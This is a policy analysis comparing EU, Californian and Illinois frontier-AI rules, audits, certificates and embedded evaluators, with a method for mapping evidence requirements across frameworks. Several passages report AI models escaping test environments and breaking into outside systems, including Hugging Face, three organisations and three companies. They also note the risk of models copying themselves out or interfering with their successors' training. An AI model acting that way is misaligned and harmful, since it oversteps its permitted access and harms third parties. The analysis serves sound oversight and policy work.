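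The Code's most carefully drafted substitution clause concerns security. Appendix 4 pairs security objectives with measures. For example, one objective is to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company, and a matching measure is to run the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. A developer may replace many of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, but must justify the replacement in its Model Report. The Code therefore accepts functionally equivalent measures, but it specifies the function they must serve and assigns someone to check them.

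California's clause on "substantially equivalent" federal rules covers only incident reporting, so it cannot excuse a developer from publishing a transparency report. It also doesn't let the state recognise EU rules, even stricter ones. For example, the Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while California's usual deadline for critical safety incidents is fifteen days.

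A developer that wants to use a recognised federal rule must first declare this to the emergency office. If it then breaks the federal rule, it also violates California's law. The office must withdraw recognition if the federal rule stops being equivalent, a situation that AI crosswalks rarely cover.

SB 53 gives developers flexibility only in the form of their transparency reports. They may include the required information in a larger document, such as the system card that many developers publish with a new model.

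### The case for one file

Someone who has prepared both reports might think this comparison exaggerates the differences. The same team would run the same tests for both, and the most serious risks largely overlap. SB 53 lets a developer include its report in a larger document, while the Code lets a developer submit its Model Report through a public link and refer to information it has already given the AI Office. Alder could therefore write one file to the EU's standard, add California's extra items, and publish a redacted version. Developers that have signed the Code's safety chapter already have to write the EU report, which is the harder part.

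This is a good argument about cost, and large developers will probably work this way. But the file serves both regimes only because Alder wrote it with both in mind. Someone had to notice that the EU report lacked a contact address and that the Californian one lacked a justification, and they couldn't have learned either from the crosswalk entry "Model Report – transparency report".

A cautious lawyer might also make the public report shorter and vaguer than the version for the AI Office, which should explain the developer's doubts and assumptions at length. Competitors and journalists will read whatever is published, and SB 53 penalises large developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

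A developer can write one framework to serve several laws, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework. If a large developer publishes one framework for both regimes, California's rule that it must follow its own framework could let the state's attorney general enforce a promise meant for the AI Office. California's law limits this somewhat by defining a framework as procedures for managing catastrophic risk, which probably excludes most of what the EU wants on manipulation. A developer could also label which commitments belong to which law. Otherwise, it has some reason to promise less in a shared framework than in one written only for the AI Office.

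### EU enforcement since August 2026

In March, before the AI Office could compel developers to provide information, an official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share it, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and Mätzler dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

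By then the office had urgent questions to ask. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic had said that Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

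OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Euronews reported that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Her questions on security included whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

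This is the best evidence so far of how the AI Office treats what developers send it, and it suggests that the office will ask for more when it can't find the answers it needs in a file. But it isn't clear from the reports which documents fell short, or why. They might have been Model Reports or just letters about the incidents, so it's too early to conclude that the office has found anyone's Model Report inadequate.

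In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code's signatories agreed to assess risks during development, but the Code is voluntary, and the Commission's power to fine comes from the Act.

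If the lawyers are right, California's confidential summaries could become the more dependable source of official information about unreleased models. That isn't certain, because SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", and a developer might argue that testing a model doesn't count as using it.

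## Outside checks compared: certificates, audits and evaluations

A management certificate, a compliance audit and a month of attempts to make a model misbehave could all go in a crosswalk row called "independent assessment". To tell them apart, a mapper can ask what the outside assessors examined, what criterion they used, what access they had, and who may publish the result.

| Arrangement | What someone examines | Criterion | Access | Who publishes |
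|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management system | The standard | Documents, records and staff | The company shows its certificate, and the audit report usually stays private |
| AI Act conformity assessment | One high-risk system | The Act's requirements | Often no outsider takes part | The company declares that the system conforms |
| Illinois audit | Whether a developer followed the required procedures | The statute and the developer's own framework | Whatever the audit reasonably needs | The developer, with redactions |
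| EU code's external evaluation | The model | No fixed pass mark | The model, including a version with few safeguards | Depends on the evaluator's agreement with the developer |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, practices and incidents | METR's judgement | Close to an employee's | METR, with narrow redactions |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Agreed parts of its safety work | The assessors' judgement | Agreed models, records and staff | The assessors, with redactions and possible delays |

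### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

A company that wants this certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors usually work in two stages. They first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. Then they interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents describe. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that the certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

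The standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The company decides which controls it needs to address its risks and justifies leaving out the rest. It also chooses which part of its business the management system covers, so a customer should read the scope on the certificate. A developer could hold a certificate that covers its customer-service chatbot without changing how it trains its models.

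Suppose Rowan, the developer that deleted its test outputs every Friday, adopts a new policy. Engineers now test every model and file the results, and managers review them each quarter. The auditors find the policy, the files and the minutes of the review meetings. Rowan earns its certificate because it now runs its AI work in an orderly way. But the auditors never tried to make Rowan's models misbehave, and the standard doesn't set a level of danger at which a company should withhold a model.

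### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit or sort job applications. Before selling one, a company must show that that specific system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and a few other matters. The Act calls this a conformity assessment.

For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, the company assesses its own compliance. A firm that sells loan-scoring software to banks, for example, checks its quality management system against the Act and compares the software's technical documentation with each requirement. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to see the software before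 it goes on sale, although authorities can inspect it later and fine the firm if it doesn't comply.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. A company can assess one of these itself only if it has fully applied standards or specifications that the EU recognises for the purpose. Otherwise, a notified body (a testing organisation approved by a national authority) must examine the company's quality management system and technical documentation. The notified body can ask for the training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, request access to the trained model. AI that serves as a safety component in an already regulated product, such as a medical device, generally goes through that product's usual assessment procedure.

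A crosswalk that groups ISO certification and conformity assessment under "independent assessment" is often wrong about conformity assessment, because in most cases the company assesses its own system. ISO certification always involves an outside auditor, but the auditor examines the organisation rather than the system people will use.

### Why the certificate doesn't carry over

If a company follows a harmonised European standard, authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This "presumption of conformity" applies only to standards that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of them. The loan-scoring firm can use its ISO records as evidence, but it still has to show how they meet each requirement.

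One reason the EU didn't simply adopt the ISO standards is that they define risk differently from the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that existing international standards focus on risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose the loan-scoring software wrongly rejects 2,000 reliable borrowers because of where they live. The bank loses a little interest, which hardly affects its objectives, but some of those borrowers lose the chance to buy a home.

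The gap is narrower in practice than the definitions suggest, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, and a bank can make fair lending one of its objectives. But the bank chooses that objective, while the Act makes concern for borrowers mandatory for every bank that uses such software and every firm that sells it.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been writing standards to fit the Act. The Commission wanted them by April 2025, but the work ran late. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was prEN 18286, on quality management. It covers much of the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001, but CEN and CENELEC wrote it around the Act's own requirements, so a crosswalk between the two will probably have many close matches that don't carry the same legal weight.

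The delay contributed to a change in the law. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. As Dhiman explains, it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most had been due to apply from August 2026. Some companies would rush unnecessarily if they relied on a crosswalk that still gives the old date. A crosswalk that pairs the ISO certificate with conformity assessment currently compares a check that companies have already passed with one they don't yet have to carry out.

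Lawmakers can give a voluntary standard legal weight. Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as a basis for a defence against claims under the Act. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, which is another reason to date every row of a mapping.

### The Illinois audit

From January 2028, every large frontier developer covered by Illinois's SB 315 must hire an independent auditor each year. METR describes this as a procedural audit. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its safety framework, and whether it published the required transparency reports. The statute does not require the auditor to assess whether the models are safe.

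Other summaries make the audit sound like an examination of the models themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", and Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, files the law under "Testing requirement". Someone who searched that database for laws that make developers test their models would find Illinois's audit, although the auditor doesn't have to test anything. Another law firm's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is closer to METR's account and describes an annual audit of developers' compliance. The statute supports this reading, since it requires an "audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and that section is about frameworks and reports.

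The auditor has to understand frontier model safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer's payment to the auditor can't depend on the findings. The developer must hand over everything the audit reasonably needs, but to protect its secrets it can require the auditor to read the material on its premises, make no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement.

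The report states whether the developer "substantially complied". It explains any material departures, recommends corrections and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

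If Rowan's framework states that three engineers will question each new model for two days, the auditor will check whether they did. If so, Rowan has followed that part of its framework, even if two days is too short to learn much about a model. A sharp auditor might mention this when assessing Rowan's internal controls, but the main finding could still be favourable.

### The case for auditing procedures

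Auditors can do this now, though it may seem a poor substitute for checking whether a model is safe. The field may not be ready to verify safety cases, as Cotra argues, but an auditor can check in an afternoon whether a company's engineers ran particular tests in March and kept the outputs.

Process audits are also fairly repeatable. Two auditors who read the same test log should agree on whether it covers March, but experts who read the same transcripts may disagree about whether a model was being deceptive. Regular audits can deter neglect too. Rowan's engineers would be less likely to delete their outputs on Friday if they knew someone would ask for them in the autumn and the company had promised in its framework to keep them.

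Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is an improvement over a law like California's, which does not require an outsider to compare a developer's reports with what it did. Procedures also affect safety directly. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

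In the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations, staff had followed the usual practice of leaving internet access on. An auditor who checked only whether they had followed it would have found no problem, even though a better procedure would probably have prevented the harm.

A process audit works best when someone other than the company helps set the procedures. Illinois requires the framework to cover certain topics but mostly lets the developer decide what to promise on each, so a developer that expects a strict audit may promise less. Publishing the framework limits this somewhat, because customers and competitors can see how little the company has promised.

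### External evaluators under the EU code

Under the EU's Code of Practice, external evaluators test the model itself. According to METR's summary of the Code, they should get the same resources as the developer's own testers, including the recommended minimum of twenty business days before release. As far as security allows and the risk assessment calls for it, they should also have access to the model's internal activity, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and information such as its training data, its instructions and earlier test results. These conditions are better than those most outside testers have had.

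Under the Code, the developer should bring in such evaluators for each new frontier model and, for its most capable models, at least every six months afterwards. It can skip them if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer", or if the developer searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

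Under the Code, evaluators supply evidence that the developer uses in its report to the AI Office. The Code doesn't give them a pass mark, and they don't decide whether the developer passes. The developer's report includes or links to the evaluators' own reports as far as its confidentiality agreements allow. The Code doesn't require anyone to publish the findings, so the public may learn less from a thorough EU evaluation than from a modest Illinois audit.

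Suppose evaluators spend twenty days testing a model from Alder, the developer with the careful records, and discover that it can copy itself to an outside server. In the same month, an Illinois auditor reports that Alder has substantially complied with the law. Both could easily be right, because Alder followed its procedures and one of them uncovered a serious problem. If a mapping treated the two checks as equivalent, a customer who saw only the audit report might think an outsider had found the model safe.

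Evaluators who arrive just before release will also miss whatever happened earlier. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. While only the company's staff are using a misaligned model, it might also interfere with the training of its successor. These are reasons to place evaluators inside the company, as several developers agreed to do in autumn 2026.

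### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access", as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on misalignment risk.

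METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms appear in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company's announcement.

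Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a bank can't remove its examiner, while Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges also thinks METR would fail the independence test for accountants, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

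The point about authority is right, and it matters most after a serious disagreement, when outsiders would most need METR. But Gyges wrote a month before the company announced the terms, and the right to publish without a veto gives METR some protection. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, the report would still be public, and people would draw conclusions from the timing.

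METR's assessments of Anthropic have had different redaction terms. In March, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in an Anthropic risk report and judged that publishing the missing passages would have some downside for the company without telling the public much more about the risk. For the November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative.

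A British House of Commons committee then asked for the missing material. Anthropic's Pip White (2026) refused in a letter of 4 December, saying that it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding the material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. A mapper who writes "assessed by METR" should therefore also say which assessment it was and what Anthropic could remove from it.

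Anthropic pays a second evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors are backed by professional standards and regulators, which embedded evaluators so far lack.

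### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work there: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They are doing quite different jobs.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone could detect it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares Goodfire's work to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's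 own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of a reviewer's terms. It describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

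This is an evaluation of evaluations. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests for deception are good, OpenAI's future test results will be more credible, but the finding won't show that any particular model is honest. Listing it in a crosswalk row headed "third-party model evaluation" would be a mistake much like the one in the database entry on Illinois.

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, its staff can publish something they learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group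 Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

Colleagues often mention problems that nobody has written down, so these limits could matter more than a restriction on files. Apollo itself had argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires employee-level access. OpenAI replied to the critics that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's plans give that reply some support, since it expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't final.

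Findings may also be published late. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives people, because the developer may not be able to fix the problem quickly and customers are using the model in the meantime.

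Transluce will record its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. If every evaluator did this, a mapper could compare those conditions directly instead of piecing them together from blog posts and news reports.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

American developers have also pledged outside checks under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which signed it in September, says the pledge is to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord.

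On that reading, one company could keep its promise by hiring an accounting firm to review its paperwork, and another by letting a research laboratory test its models. Both could say they have an outside check under the Accord, so a buyer would need to ask which kind.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Even two audits of the same procedures can differ in how thoroughly the auditors looked. To give reasonable assurance, the stronger of two levels, auditors gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then state an opinion such as "the company complied in all material respects". To give limited assurance, they do less work, mostly asking questions and following up anything that looks odd. They then report that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had failed to comply.

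The strength of an audit's evidence depends on how much the auditor checks. Suppose Alder has 400 test records, and 20 of them lack the name of the person who judged the result. An auditor who reads ten records at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the faulty ones, while an auditor who reads sixty has about a 96% chance. If neither finds a fault, both can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention, but the second auditor's statement is much stronger evidence.

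A mapping should record which kind of assurance an audit gives. Illinois requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, so auditors there may well have to specify the kind of assurance they give. The ISO certificate records that a company met the standard but does not specify a kind of assurance.

Neither kind of assurance makes up for a weak criterion. An auditor could read all of Rowan's records and give reasonable assurance that three engineers questioned each model for two days. An evaluator who tried for a month to make Rowan's model misbehave might offer only a tentative opinion, but the hospital considering buying a model would still learn more from the evaluator.

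*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale specifically for frontier developers. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The levels account for access and duration, which the traditional terms mostly leave to the auditor, and would give regulators a quick way to state how deep a check they want.

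However, a single scale works poorly for checks that are strong in different ways. Apollo can study unreleased models at OpenAI for four months, but only within an agreed scope. An Illinois auditor returns every year and can demand whatever the audit reasonably needs, but does not have to test a model. Giving each a level would make one look better than the other, but a regulator would choose Apollo to find out about hidden misbehaviour and the auditor to find out whether a company keeps its promises.

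## How to build a mapping that shows differences in evidence

An ordinary crosswalk has one cell for each pair of requirements, which isn't enough for a developer deciding whether to reuse a file. A mapper can supply the rest by recording evidence separately from subject matter. This takes five steps:

1. Write down who will rely on the mapping, and for what decision.
2. State the problem the two requirements share, once for reducing the risk and once for convincing outsiders.
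3. Split each requirement's evidence demand into its seven parts.
4. Record how the two requirements relate in subject and, separately, in evidence, in both directions.
5. Mark each part that the texts leave open, and note what would settle it.

### Filling in a row

Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to document a use case before they compare anything. The use case, which can be a single sentence, covers who will use the mapping and why, what types of items it pairs, in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. For a mapping of evidence, it should name a decision, such as "Alder's lawyers will decide whether the company can send its EU report to California unchanged." A mapping for a historian of AI law could be much less detailed.

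The use case also limits the amount of work, which is the most obvious objection to this method. Seven parts for each of two requirements make 14 entries per row, so a 20-row mapping has 280. At ten minutes an entry, one person would need about 47 hours. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a document with ten broad concepts, a hundred narrower ones and a thousand very narrow ones, and warn that mapping all thousand may be impractical and give users more detail than they want. It is better to draw up a plain crosswalk first and do the full work only for the rows someone will rely on, which might be five for a company entering one new market.

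The mapper states the shared problem twice, once as reducing a risk and once as convincing outsiders that the risk is reduced, because two requirements can match on the first and differ on the second. Alder and Rowan had equally safe models, but only Alder had kept the records to show that its model was safe. If the mapper can't describe the problem more precisely than "safety", the pair is too broad for a useful row.

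When splitting the evidence demand, the mapper should quote the text behind each entry so that readers can dispute the entry. Lee and colleagues offer useful labels for kinds of evidence, including test results, expert judgement, data from real use, and evidence about a model's internal mechanisms. They also classify arguments, so a mapper can record whether a developer must show that a model's risk is low or only that it is no higher than an earlier model's.

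NIST's set relations, such as "subset of" and "intersects with", work well for comparing the subject matter of requirements. For evidence, it is enough to ask whether a file that satisfied requirement A would also satisfy requirement B. The mapper answers yes, no or not settled, then asks the same question with A and B swapped. A row counts as a match in one direction only if every part passes, since delivering a file on time doesn't make up for a missing outside test. The mapper also records the consequence of failure, such as a fine, but leaves it out of this count because it isn't something evidence can satisfy.

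Some parts of the mapping will remain open. A law may require nothing on a point, in which case any file passes, or it may use a word such as "adequate", whose meaning nobody can be sure of until officials have applied it. The mapper needs to distinguish these cases and record which documents they searched, because a requirement in a separate guidance note is easy to miss. In *RegDivergence-101*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared American and European rules on medicines. They labelled a regulator "silent" on a topic only after searching its guidance, its published answers to questions and its reflection papers, and even then treated the label as only moderately certain.

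### A complete row on loss of control

Suppose Alder's lawyers want to know whether one file can serve as both the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report. The mapper uses the July 2025 Code of Practice and SB 53 as it stands in December 2026, and assumes that Alder is large enough for both to apply.

Both requirements address the risk that a developer might release a model that people could lose control of. They also address the assurance problem that outsiders can't otherwise judge how well the developer has assessed that risk. The EU's requirement covers a broader subject, because California counts loss of control only when it could contribute to a catastrophe. California's provision on models that autonomously commit serious crimes gets its own row.

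| Part | EU Model Report | California transparency report | Will the EU file do in California? | Will the Californian file do in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk is acceptable | Alder assessed the risk under its own framework, with these results | No, Alder must add a summary tied to that framework | No, it doesn't have to reach a conclusion |
| Kind of evidence | Results, methods and sample outputs | A summary of assessments and results | Yes | No, it lacks the samples |
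| Degree of support | A detailed justification, by criteria Alder chooses | None specified | Yes | Not settled |
| Producer and burden | Alder, normally with outside evaluators; it holds the model back if it can't justify release | Alder; the state has to prove a violation | Yes | Only if outside evaluators took part |
| Checker and access | The AI Office, almost always unredacted | Anyone, with redactions | No, Alder must make a public version | No, Alder must restore what it redacted |
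| Timing | By release, then regular updates | By release of each new or substantially modified model | Yes | At release, but not afterwards |
| Consequence | A fine of up to 3% of yearly sales | Up to $1 million per violation | Not counted | Not counted |

Neither file can be reused unchanged, but Alder has much more work left if it starts with the Californian one. A single colour for the whole row, like those Seth and Sankarapu gave to legal instruments, would hide this difference. The mapper should therefore end each row with a short list of what each file would need to meet the other requirement.

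The row also has two open points. The AI Office hasn't published a decision on how much justification is enough, and such a decision would settle the first point. The second is that SB 53 doesn't specify how long or detailed a summary must be. The mapper has taken this to mean that the law requires only the items it lists, but California's attorney general might argue that two lines aren't a summary. A court case would probably settle this.

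Even a mapping this detailed doesn't require access to developers' confidential evidence, because it describes only what someone has to show and to whom. Nothing in the row above is secret. Secrecy does make the open points harder to settle, because developers send their Model Reports to the AI Office privately and outsiders rarely learn which reports it found inadequate. The office could help by publishing anonymised reasons for its follow-up questions, such as "the testers had no version without safeguards".

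### How 90% on subject can be 30% on evidence

The next example is invented. Framework B has 20 requirements, and a mapper compares each with framework A. A company already has a complete file for A.

| Result | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, and the file will do for B | 6 | 30% |
| Same subject, but the file won't do for B | 8 | 40% |
| Same subject, but it isn't settled whether the file will do | 4 | 20% |
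| No matching subject in A | 2 | 10% |

An ordinary crosswalk would correctly show 18 matches out of 20, or 90%, but the company can count on reusing its evidence for only six requirements, or 30%. If officials accepted the file on all four unsettled rows, that would rise to ten, or 50%. Reuse in the opposite direction needs a separate count. A file prepared for B might satisfy A in 13 of the 18 shared rows.

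Neither percentage reflects how much each row matters. If the six successes concern contact details and record retention, and one of the eight failures is the row on loss of control, even 30% overstates the mapping's success.

Governments that hope for mutual recognition, in which each accepts work done under the other's rules, may dislike a table that lowers the figure from 90% to 30%. Officials who oppose recognition could quote only the lower figure. That is a real drawback, but recognition based on the higher figure could collapse as suddenly as the EU's Safe Harbour decision did.

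Negotiators can also use the detailed table to see which changes would make more rows reusable, which a column of ticks wouldn't show. Suppose five of the eight failures occur because B requires an outside evaluator and A doesn't. If A's authorities added that requirement, or companies arranged such evaluations themselves, the number of reusable rows would rise from six to eleven, or 55% of the total.

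### Giving a reviewer the other framework's file

So far the mapper has only predicted what a reviewer would accept. To test the predictions, someone can give a file that satisfied framework A to a reviewer who normally applies framework B, without showing them the mapping. For each requirement, the reviewer accepts the evidence, rejects it or asks for more, and writes down what is missing.

In the 20-row example, suppose the reviewer accepts the file on five of the six rows where the mapper expected success, two of the eight where the mapper expected failure, and three of the four unsettled ones. The company can then reuse its evidence on ten rows instead of the six the mapper expected. The one row where the mapper expected success and the reviewer refused needs attention first, because a company relying on the mapping would have submitted inadequate evidence. The two rows where the mapper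 expected failure and the reviewer accepted would only have caused unnecessary work.

The check needs a control because some reviewers are strict with everyone. The organisers should mix in a few files prepared for B and put all the files into the same format. If a reviewer also rejects the files prepared for B, that reviewer's rejections are weak evidence of a difference between the frameworks. At least two reviewers should read each file, since one might be unusually strict.

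Developers won't hand real safety files to strangers. Reviewers could read them on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as Illinois lets developers require of auditors. The organisers could also write an invented file and plant a weakness in it, such as a test that nobody repeated after the model was retrained. Invented files are easy to share and reuse. But reviewers may be more lenient or more severe when no real release depends on their answer, so a few tests with real files would still be worthwhile.

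The nearest precedent comes from company reports on modern slavery. *AIMSCheck* (2025) maps the reporting criteria of Australia, the UK and Canada so that software can help review statements from all three countries. Nine of Australia's eleven criteria have counterparts in at least one of the other two countries. To get one-to-one matches, the paper merges detailed criteria into broader ones and leaves out criteria unique to one country. This is sensible for comparing statements on common ground, but someone mapping evidence should avoid it because a regulator may check the details that were merged.

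### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

Another objection is that the entries depend on the mapper's judgement. They do, and the way to find out how much is to have two people code the rows independently. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of rows on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own proportion of answers. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

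Suppose two coders go through the 20 rows and answer yes if a file for A would do for B, and otherwise no.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 5 | 1 |
| **First coder: no** | 2 | 12 |

They agree on 17 of the 20 rows, so *p*ₒ = 0.85. The first coder said yes to 6 rows (30%) and the second to 7 (35%). By chance they would both say yes on 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105 of the rows and both say no on 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, so *p*ₑ = 0.56. Then

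κ = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.29 / 0.44 ≈ 0.66.

By a common rule of thumb, a kappa above 0.6 is substantial agreement. But kappa is unstable with so few rows. If the second coder changed one answer to match the first coder's sixth yes, kappa would rise to 0.78.

Kappa can also fall when raw agreement rises. Suppose the same coders judge whether the subjects match. Each finds 18 matches, and they agree on 17 of them and on one of the mismatches. Raw agreement is 90%, but because both coders say yes so often, chance alone would produce 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. A mapper should therefore publish the full table of answers along with kappa.

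*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems wherever a "shall", "must" or "may" introduces a separate obligation, which gives 111 candidates. Removing permissions, duties of public bodies and sentences that only introduce others leaves 87 requirements. Anyone who follows the same steps should get the same list, so this is a good way to prepare the rows of a mapping.

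Four coders then sorted the requirements by whether they mainly addressed an AI-specific risk, a process, or documentation. They had first practised on 21 of the requirements and revised their instructions until they agreed well enough. On the full set, kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across pairs of coders and categories. The coders agreed least about which requirements mainly addressed AI-specific risks, the category the study most depended on.

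Even high agreement doesn't show that the coders are right. All four worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that people with similar backgrounds may share a misreading. An engineer and a lawyer would be a better pair for mapping evidence. If they still disagree after discussing a row, the mapper should publish both answers, because regulators may well disagree too.

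### Methods that go part of the way

Dhiman's taxonomy of August 2026 compares ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act on five separate layers: purpose, what each one governs, how it treats risk, its controls, and its evidence and assurance. The last layer shows that the ISO standard leads to a certificate and an audit trail, while the AI Act leads to technical documentation, logs and a declaration of conformity. The taxonomy also keeps each framework's conclusion about risk, so a system can be high-risk in law even if a company measures its risk as low.

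But the evidence layer describes whole frameworks and mostly lists types of documents, so a reader can't tell how convincing a particular document must be or who has to accept it. In Dhiman's example of credit-scoring software, one set of records serves for certification, internal governance and the AI Act. That may be achievable, but no auditor or regulator has tested it, and he notes that the taxonomy still lacks field studies.

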